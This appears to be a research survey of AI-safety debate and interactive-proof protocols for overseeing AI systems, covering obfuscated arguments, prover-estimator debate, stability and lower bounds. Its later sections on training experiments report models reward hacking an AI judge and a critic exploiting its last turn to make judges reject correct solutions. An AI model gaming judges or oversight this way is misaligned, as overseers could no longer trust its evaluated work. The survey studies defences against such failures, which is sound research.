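Classical interactive proofs need an exact description of the whole computation. This is a problem for AI safety, where some steps may consist of asking a person for a judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat the person, or a database such as the web, as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can see. They want one prover to convince a verifier that a computation with many oracle questions produced the claimed result, while the verifier asks the oracle only a few questions.

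Debate can handle oracles, but Chen and colleagues object that it needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that no single-prover method can handle every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all, which is the same problem that underlies obfuscated arguments.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computations. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most economical method for such computations has four steps:

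1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change any entry later.
3. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation outputs "yes" if it uses the answers in the list.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier then puts the same questions to the oracle.

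If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the chance that every check misses them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e² ≈ 14%

More checks reduce this further. If fewer entries are wrong, the errors can't have changed the output, so the verifier doesn't need to find them.

Suppose a council wants to know whether most of 10,000 letters support a plan, and the margin is large enough that misreading 100 letters wouldn't change the result. Then ε is 1%, and a person has to read only 200 letters. Reading 600 lowers the chance of missing a dishonest count to about 0.2%. These figures would be the same for a million letters if ε were still 1%.

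The 1,024-leaf argument for F doesn't qualify, because one wrong answer overturns it. To catch a single error with this method, ε would have to be below 1/1,024, which requires more checks than there are leaves. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human mistakes but not against a liar who concentrates the errors. With three people per leaf, there are 3,072 answers, and two false answers about the same leaf are enough to change the result.

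Chen and colleagues' opening example, checking that every passage of a long legal contract is correct, has the same difficulty. A single bad passage changes the verdict, so the computation isn't robust unless people accept a contract with a few bad passages.

The second approach drops robustness and instead assumes that a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle's answers. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so if the prover changes even one answer, its polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere. A single random check will then almost certainly expose the lie. This spreads the error over nearly every place the verifier might look, whereas an obfuscated argument keeps it in one place.

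Any database can be put into this form, but the random check usually falls on a point that doesn't correspond to an ordinary entry, so the oracle must be able to answer there too. It is hard to see what answering at such a point would mean for a person, who can only judge questions that make sense.

The table compares the four methods, leaving out minor factors. D is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and d is the number of layers of oracle questions. Questions in later layers can depend on earlier answers.

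| Assumption | Dishonest provers it resists | Oracle questions from the verifier | Rounds of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | All | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | All | d/ε | d × D |
| Robust, with cryptography | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 | Grows with the logarithm of the input's length |

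In all four, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in the size of the whole computation. The prover has to work through every step and consult the oracle throughout, whereas debaters in a recursive debate expand only the disputed branch. If the tree of arguments is too large to write out, the prover cannot finish, even if the verifier has little work to do.

Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and they don't know which realistic oversight tasks are robust. The mathematics also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* questions this assumption for human reviewers, who may misapply a check even when the protocol is sound.

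A more basic limit is that the verifier must have a description of the computation, even one it is too weak to run. The approach therefore covers long procedures that people understand but lack the resources to carry out, but not tasks that people don't know how to do, which Chen and colleagues leave as an open problem. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues is more flexible because it fixes only the rule for combining answers and lets a debater propose the subclaims during the debate.

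## Debate protocols that reject fragile decompositions, and what they imply for other schemes

The single prover in an interactive proof has to carry out the whole computation. Recent debate protocols keep two AI systems and limit the kinds of argument that can win.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument in a form that a human could judge. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and someone has to judge what counts as a clear flaw. Alice predicts what an expert would say about each study.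 Bob picks a prediction he thinks is wrong, and a person checks it.

When the whole argument is written out, Alice has no unexpanded part in which to hide a flaw. Bob can predict the human verdict on every step, so he can find a false step by checking them all, which takes about as much work as writing them. But this only works when the argument is short enough to write out in full. If the debaters expand only the disputed parts, obfuscation becomes possible again.

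*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer her subquestions. Suppose she claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a thousand ranges. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims knowledge she lacks. A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know" about Bob's number while Alice still claimed to know about the original. The reply was that Bob would indeed need some argument that the two problems are equally hard, and that nobody knew how to formalise this usefully. Bob also can't prepare a test for some cryptographic puzzles, because even finding a puzzle together with its solution is hard.

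### Making Alice prove the estimates wrong

Prover-estimator debate, published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, only requires Bob to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, whereas he previously had to find the false one. Alice then has to say which of his estimates are wrong and whether each is too high or too low.

A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for yes. Alice earns a small reward if an answer drawn at random with Bob's probability matches hers.
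2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination using Bob's probabilities. The result is 1 if that combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. Bob loses whatever she earns.
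5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for it.
6. At the lowest level, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor from each round to the next, so the human verdict at the end counts most.

The four-leaf argument for the false statement F shows how this works. Bob gives F a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of the four leaves is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination he allows makes F false, so his numbers agree with one another. Each leaf has a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks a leaf and says that 75% is too low. If a human can settle that leaf, her average reward is

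3/4 × 0.25 − 1/4 × 0.75 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns her zero on average, so she gains nothing from her argument even though Bob can't say which leaf is false. If neither of them can locate the flaw, the default rule now favours Bob.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of leaves because the errors depend on one another. If he treated the four leaves as independent, each with a 75% chance of being true, all four would be true about 32% of the time. This would contradict the probability of zero he gave F, and Alice could profit by claiming that zero is too low.

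The protocol could fail in this example if Alice knew which leaf was false and Bob didn't. She could then pick that leaf, say "too high" and score 0.75. Bob therefore has to know whatever Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said this requirement is reasonable if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is much stronger, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

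### What the theorem guarantees

Let d be the number of levels in the debate and ρ (rho) a measure of how easily errors in the subclaims overturn the conclusion. The stakes grow by the factor ρ in each round. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two results:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her decomposition is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however much computation Bob has.
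- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the probability that her answer is right and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computation.

Completeness holds because Bob, if he denies a true claim, eventually has to contradict himself or face the human's verdict. Because the stakes grow, Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

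Soundness holds even if Alice's decomposition is unstable and nobody can answer her subclaims. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, she loses about a tenth of the reward she could have earned honestly. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so a single debate doesn't prove who was right.

Bob's computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q. The bound on it contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten. Alice can therefore split each claim into only a few parts.

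To construct Bob, the proof starts by giving every combination equal probability. It then adjusts these probabilities whenever a test built from Alice's abilities can distinguish them from the true answers. This takes only a limited number of adjustments, but each one uses the true answers, which developers don't have. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers still have to find him by training.

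The result also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob responds. In training, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. In prover-verifier games, the verifier has to commit before the prover does.

### Stability and the corrected definition

A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold however the errors depend on one another.

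Without this condition, Bob could defeat an honest Alice by being slightly wrong about every subclaim. Suppose a true conclusion rests on 100 true subclaims. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, though he doesn't know which. He can consistently give each subclaim a 99% probability. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice has almost nothing to win at the next level.

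The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Its definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a subclaim is to be true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits errors in marginal probabilities, meaning how likely each subclaim is to be true on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became coauthors of the 2026 version.

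The old definition could make an argument look much more stable than it was. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim counts as true if a majority do. Bob says there is a 38% chance that 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are wrong together. Each paper then has only about a 10% chance of being wrong, but the claim has a 38% chance of losing its majority. If each paper had at most a 10% chance of being wrong even when Bob knew which others were wrong, the errors couldn't cluster like this, and the majority would fail less than 1% of the time.

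Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The 2025 version argued that Alice can construct one by majority vote whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", which the 2025 version had already listed as an open problem. If ten papers use the same flawed dataset, for instance, a judge may count one piece of evidence ten times. The post's author says that no specialist has checked it.

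One commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post noted that the condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Another gave the non-mathematical example of inferring whether the largest person in the world is a man from an estimate of how often a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman. In a population of billions, a small change in that estimate around 50% can reverse the answer.

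Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look obfuscated.

### A simpler protocol with random checks

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without requiring Bob to estimate probabilities. At each level, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must support the claim under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote. Bob then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument,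 and the debate moves to that subclaim. At the bottom level, Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose a liar must make enough errors to reverse the conclusion but can choose at random where to put them. The liar wants to minimize the highest chance that any one answer is wrong. If that minimum is 1/ρ, the fractional block sensitivity is ρ. Bob can use the same calculation to choose his checks so that he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ, wherever the liar puts the errors. The corrected stability condition limits ρ.

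In the earlier example of published papers, Alice says that two thirds support a claim that needs a majority, and one random check catches a lie with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4. If she claims a share s and is lying, at least s − 1/2 of all the papers must be false entries in her list, which gives ρ = s / (s − 1/2):

| Share that Alice says supports the claim | Chance that one check finds a lie | ρ |
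| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 33% | 3 |
| 67% | 25% | 4 |
| 60% | 17% | 6 |
| 55% | 9% | 11 |
| 50 papers out of 99 | 2% | 50 |

With d levels, one run of the protocol catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If each split produces 99 papers and ρ = 4, three levels produce 970,299 leaves, but one run still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 290 runs raise the chance to 99%.

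Bob only has to know how the subclaims combine, not whether any of them is true. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, but they report no training experiments.

They also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. Their proof gives the checker every advantage. It sees the entire tree, has an honest Bob to help, can talk to Alice, and can choose each check after seeing the results of earlier ones. But it can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking for a human judgment on it. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves ask the same question, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must consult at least

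(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

leaves. For ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, that is 52 leaves, including any that Bob checks himself by predicting the human's verdict. With fewer checks, a liar could put the errors where the checker is unlikely to look.

The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the checker can ask questions but can't use any knowledge of how people arrive at their answers. Some interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the exact description of a computation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would be like reading the code that implements that judgment. A weaker assumption about how people judge might still lead to a better protocol.

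### Why the N-leaf tree stays out of reach

Suppose a conclusion requires all q of its subclaims to be true. One false subclaim overturns it, and a liar can put this error anywhere, so each subclaim needs only a 1/q chance of being wrong. The conjunction therefore has sensitivity ρ = q, and one random check finds the flaw with probability 1/q.

The argument for F with N leaves is a conjunction. Presented as a single list of 1,024 leaves, it has ρ = 1,024. Presented as ten rounds of splitting in two, it has ρ = 2 at each level, which gives

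2¹⁰ = 1,024

Random checking takes about as much work as checking every leaf. The sensitivity limit alone would not reject the second version, because its ρ of 2 is low. But developers also have to limit the depth, or the number of runs becomes too large. With limits of ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice can't present a conjunction of more than 4³ = 64 leaves.

The protocols thus exclude the N-leaf tree instead of solving it. They would also exclude a correct proof with 1,024 necessary steps, even if Alice could answer questions about every step. For such proofs, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

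That would leave out long arguments that no computer can check, such as a historical or legal argument in which every link is necessary. Barnes would like a protocol that accepts these arguments when the debaters can quickly tell which part to attack. Mathematical concepts help them quickly judge a doubtful step in a primality proof, but they have nothing similar for the ranges of factors. Bob does not use such knowledge in Li and colleagues' protocol, and they ask whether a better protocol could.

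### The lower bound outside debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation also occurs in amplification, but neither paper works out what its results imply for other schemes. The claims below about amplification, reward modeling and market making are therefore inferences, except for those with a named source.

Irving describes amplification and debate as two ways to speed up the evaluation of a very large tree of computation. In principle, people could follow every branch. Safety then depends on whether the full computation would be safe even with small changes, and on whether training produces the result of such a computation. Systematic human bias can make even the full computation go wrong, but Irving thinks some protocols may be able to compensate for certain kinds of bias.

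The lower bound limits how much of the tree someone can skip and still be sure of the result. Its proof doesn't depend on a second debater, so it should also apply to a person who audits an answer from the amplified model X by consulting leaves of its tree. If the answer depends on 1,024 leaves all being true, and the auditor doesn't know where errors are likely, the auditor needs to consult nearly all of them to be reliably right.

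The bound limits what an auditor can guarantee about X's answers, but X could still be right most of the time. The bound assumes the worst possible placement of errors, while the mistakes of a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone may cluster where an auditor would look. X's training data has also taught it something about how people judge, so human judgment isn't a complete black box to it.

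How much the bound matters for recursive reward modeling depends on what the assistant can inspect. In the hospital example, the claim that no two of the 1,000 functions cause a fault together is a conjunction of 499,500 claims, one for each pair. An assistant that could only run pairs of functions and observe the results would have to test almost all of them. But code isn't a black box, because the assistant can read it and see which functions share data. The bound matters more when the leaves are expert judgments about a research plan, because the assistant can't inspect how an expert reaches a verdict.

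### Could amplification require stable decompositions?

H, who splits the questions, could compute ρ for each split without knowing any of the answers, and reject any split above a limit. For example, H couldn't conclude that a hundred-page design is safe by asking whether each page is free of serious problems, because that split has ρ = 100. H would have to look for several lines of evidence on the safety of the whole design and accept the conclusion only if a clear majority supported it.

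Stability would then limit how much errors can grow on the way up the tree. Suppose that X gets each leaf wrong at most 0.1% of the time. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the final answer is wrong at most

4³ × 0.1% = 6.4%

of the time, not counting new errors that X makes when it learns the answers at each level. With ρ = 10, the limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Both figures are for the worst case. If the errors were independent, a majority vote among many lines of evidence would remove most of them.

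H could also use Bob's random checks. Starting from an answer by X, H would follow one path down the tree, choosing each branch with the probabilities that Li and colleagues prescribe, and have a person judge the leaf. If X's top-level answer is wrong and every split stays within the limit, the check exposes an error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine, so amplification wouldn't need a trained opponent to run these checks.

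But for many questions, H may not find a stable split. If X knows an answer only from a pattern in its training data, there may be no separate lines of evidence that a person could combine. H would have to leave such questions unanswered, even when X is right.

Reward modeling could move the burden of proof in the same way. In a software example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice changes a program and Bob reviews the change. Finding a bug may be hard, but Bob can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Alice has to provide enough tests that the code probably works even though Bob doubts each test on its own. If her code is so tangled that neither of them can find the bugs, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that he is wrong.

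In the hospital example, the assistant A₂ would no longer have to name a flaw or stay silent. It could say that the 499,500 pairs probably contain a fault, and A₁ would have to provide evidence that this estimate is too pessimistic. Leike's rule of rejecting unsupported claims has a similar effect, but a human has to decide what counts as enough support. In the debate protocol, the stability limit and the rewards for both models would determine that. This would work only if A₂ knew as much about the code as A₁ did.

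### How far M resembles Bob

Like Bob, the predictor M in market making gives probabilities, and another model earns rewards by exposing its mistakes. But M predicts what H will finally believe, while Bob's probabilities have to agree from one level to the next and, at a leaf, with a human verdict.

M and Bob also have different incentives. In the dam example, Adv earned 0.55 by showing M a long calculation that raised its prediction from 30% to 85%. In prover-estimator debate, Bob could keep his estimate at 30% by saying there is a 30% chance that all 1,024 steps are correct and a 70% chance that exactly one is wrong. Each step would then have a probability above 99.9%, and Alice would earn nothing extra unless she could show that one of these numbers was wrong. M can't respond this way because it has to predict H's judgment, and H finds the calculation convincing.

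M is closest to Bob in the version where Adv can cite M's predictions about subquestions. Even there, M gives a separate probability for each subquestion, so its output can't express that exactly one of a thousand steps is wrong. To get Bob's protection, developers would have to train M to give probabilities for combinations of subquestions. They would also have to reward Adv for showing that M's prediction differs from a human verdict on a leaf, instead of for changing M's prediction. The result would be close to prover-estimator debate.

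### Training on debate games

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges answered reading comprehension questions more accurately after reading debates between models trained by debating copies of themselves. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant gain in judge accuracy.

By 2026, researchers were also asking whether debate training improves the debaters' own answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained models on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and fell. The model had learned to get high rewards without solving the problems. When two models debated, both rewards and accuracy rose.

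Researchers reported a more mixed result in July 2026. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics problems, both as a proposer that solved the problem and as a critic that attacked the solution. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the solution. The proposer became more accurate than a model trained with the same judge but no critic, and less accurate than one trained on the known answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the methods gave similar results. The comparison comes from one set of runs with a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the model without a critic.

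In the longer version of this debate, the critic spoke last and learned to exploit this. It first said that the solution seemed correct, then used its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply, to call the solution incorrect or incomplete in harsh language. The weak judge increasingly believed the critic and rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge did the same, though more slowly and less often.

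This is the failure of completeness that arises when a judge accepts a critic's claim of a flaw without being told where the flaw is. Under prover-estimator rules, a critic who gave a correct solution a low probability would lose reward if the proposer could back the solution with a stable argument. The researchers who ran the experiment suggest two other remedies: penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

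The proposer's accuracy kept rising even while the judge got worse. If the judge rejects most of the proposer's solutions, the proposer can still earn more reward by writing better ones, as long as the judge rejects good solutions somewhat less often than bad ones.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* uses a substitute for training that takes less compute. A debater writes several attempts, and the experimenters keep the one that scores best with the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters, choosing from ten attempts raised accuracy by 20–40% on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Some of the chosen attempts exploited the judge's mistakes, but adding rounds of debate reduced this.

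Selecting the critic's best attempts as well as the proposer's brought no measurable gain over keeping the critic fixed. This matters for obfuscation because the theory relies on an opponent who adapts to the liar. But the tasks had no hidden flaws that would require a better critic, so we can't tell from this result whether adaptation would help against an obfuscated argument.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues without an opponent. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only with judges above a certain level of ability.

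None of these experiments used prover-estimator debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested it with small Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages of text. The prover split a claim about the right answer into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and a stronger commercial model judged the leaves. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round and the prover every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt.

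Neither model learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave probabilities near 50% at every level. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The larger models did no better, although the largest trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are right in theory don't necessarily lead to good behaviour under ordinary training. They think the failure is structural rather than a result of small scale, but say it doesn't refute the protocol. The evidence for a structural cause is weak. Training that barely changes the prover doesn't test what the incentives would reward, and small models that can't write relevant subclaims can't produce a stable decomposition. The estimator also trained on a separate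 accuracy score instead of losing whatever the prover won, so the game differed from the one in the theorem.

Their debate trees were shallow, and they had no test set with hidden flaws. They propose adding deep trees, concealed errors and branches that are much harder to check than to write, but only after the two models learn reliably on ordinary questions.
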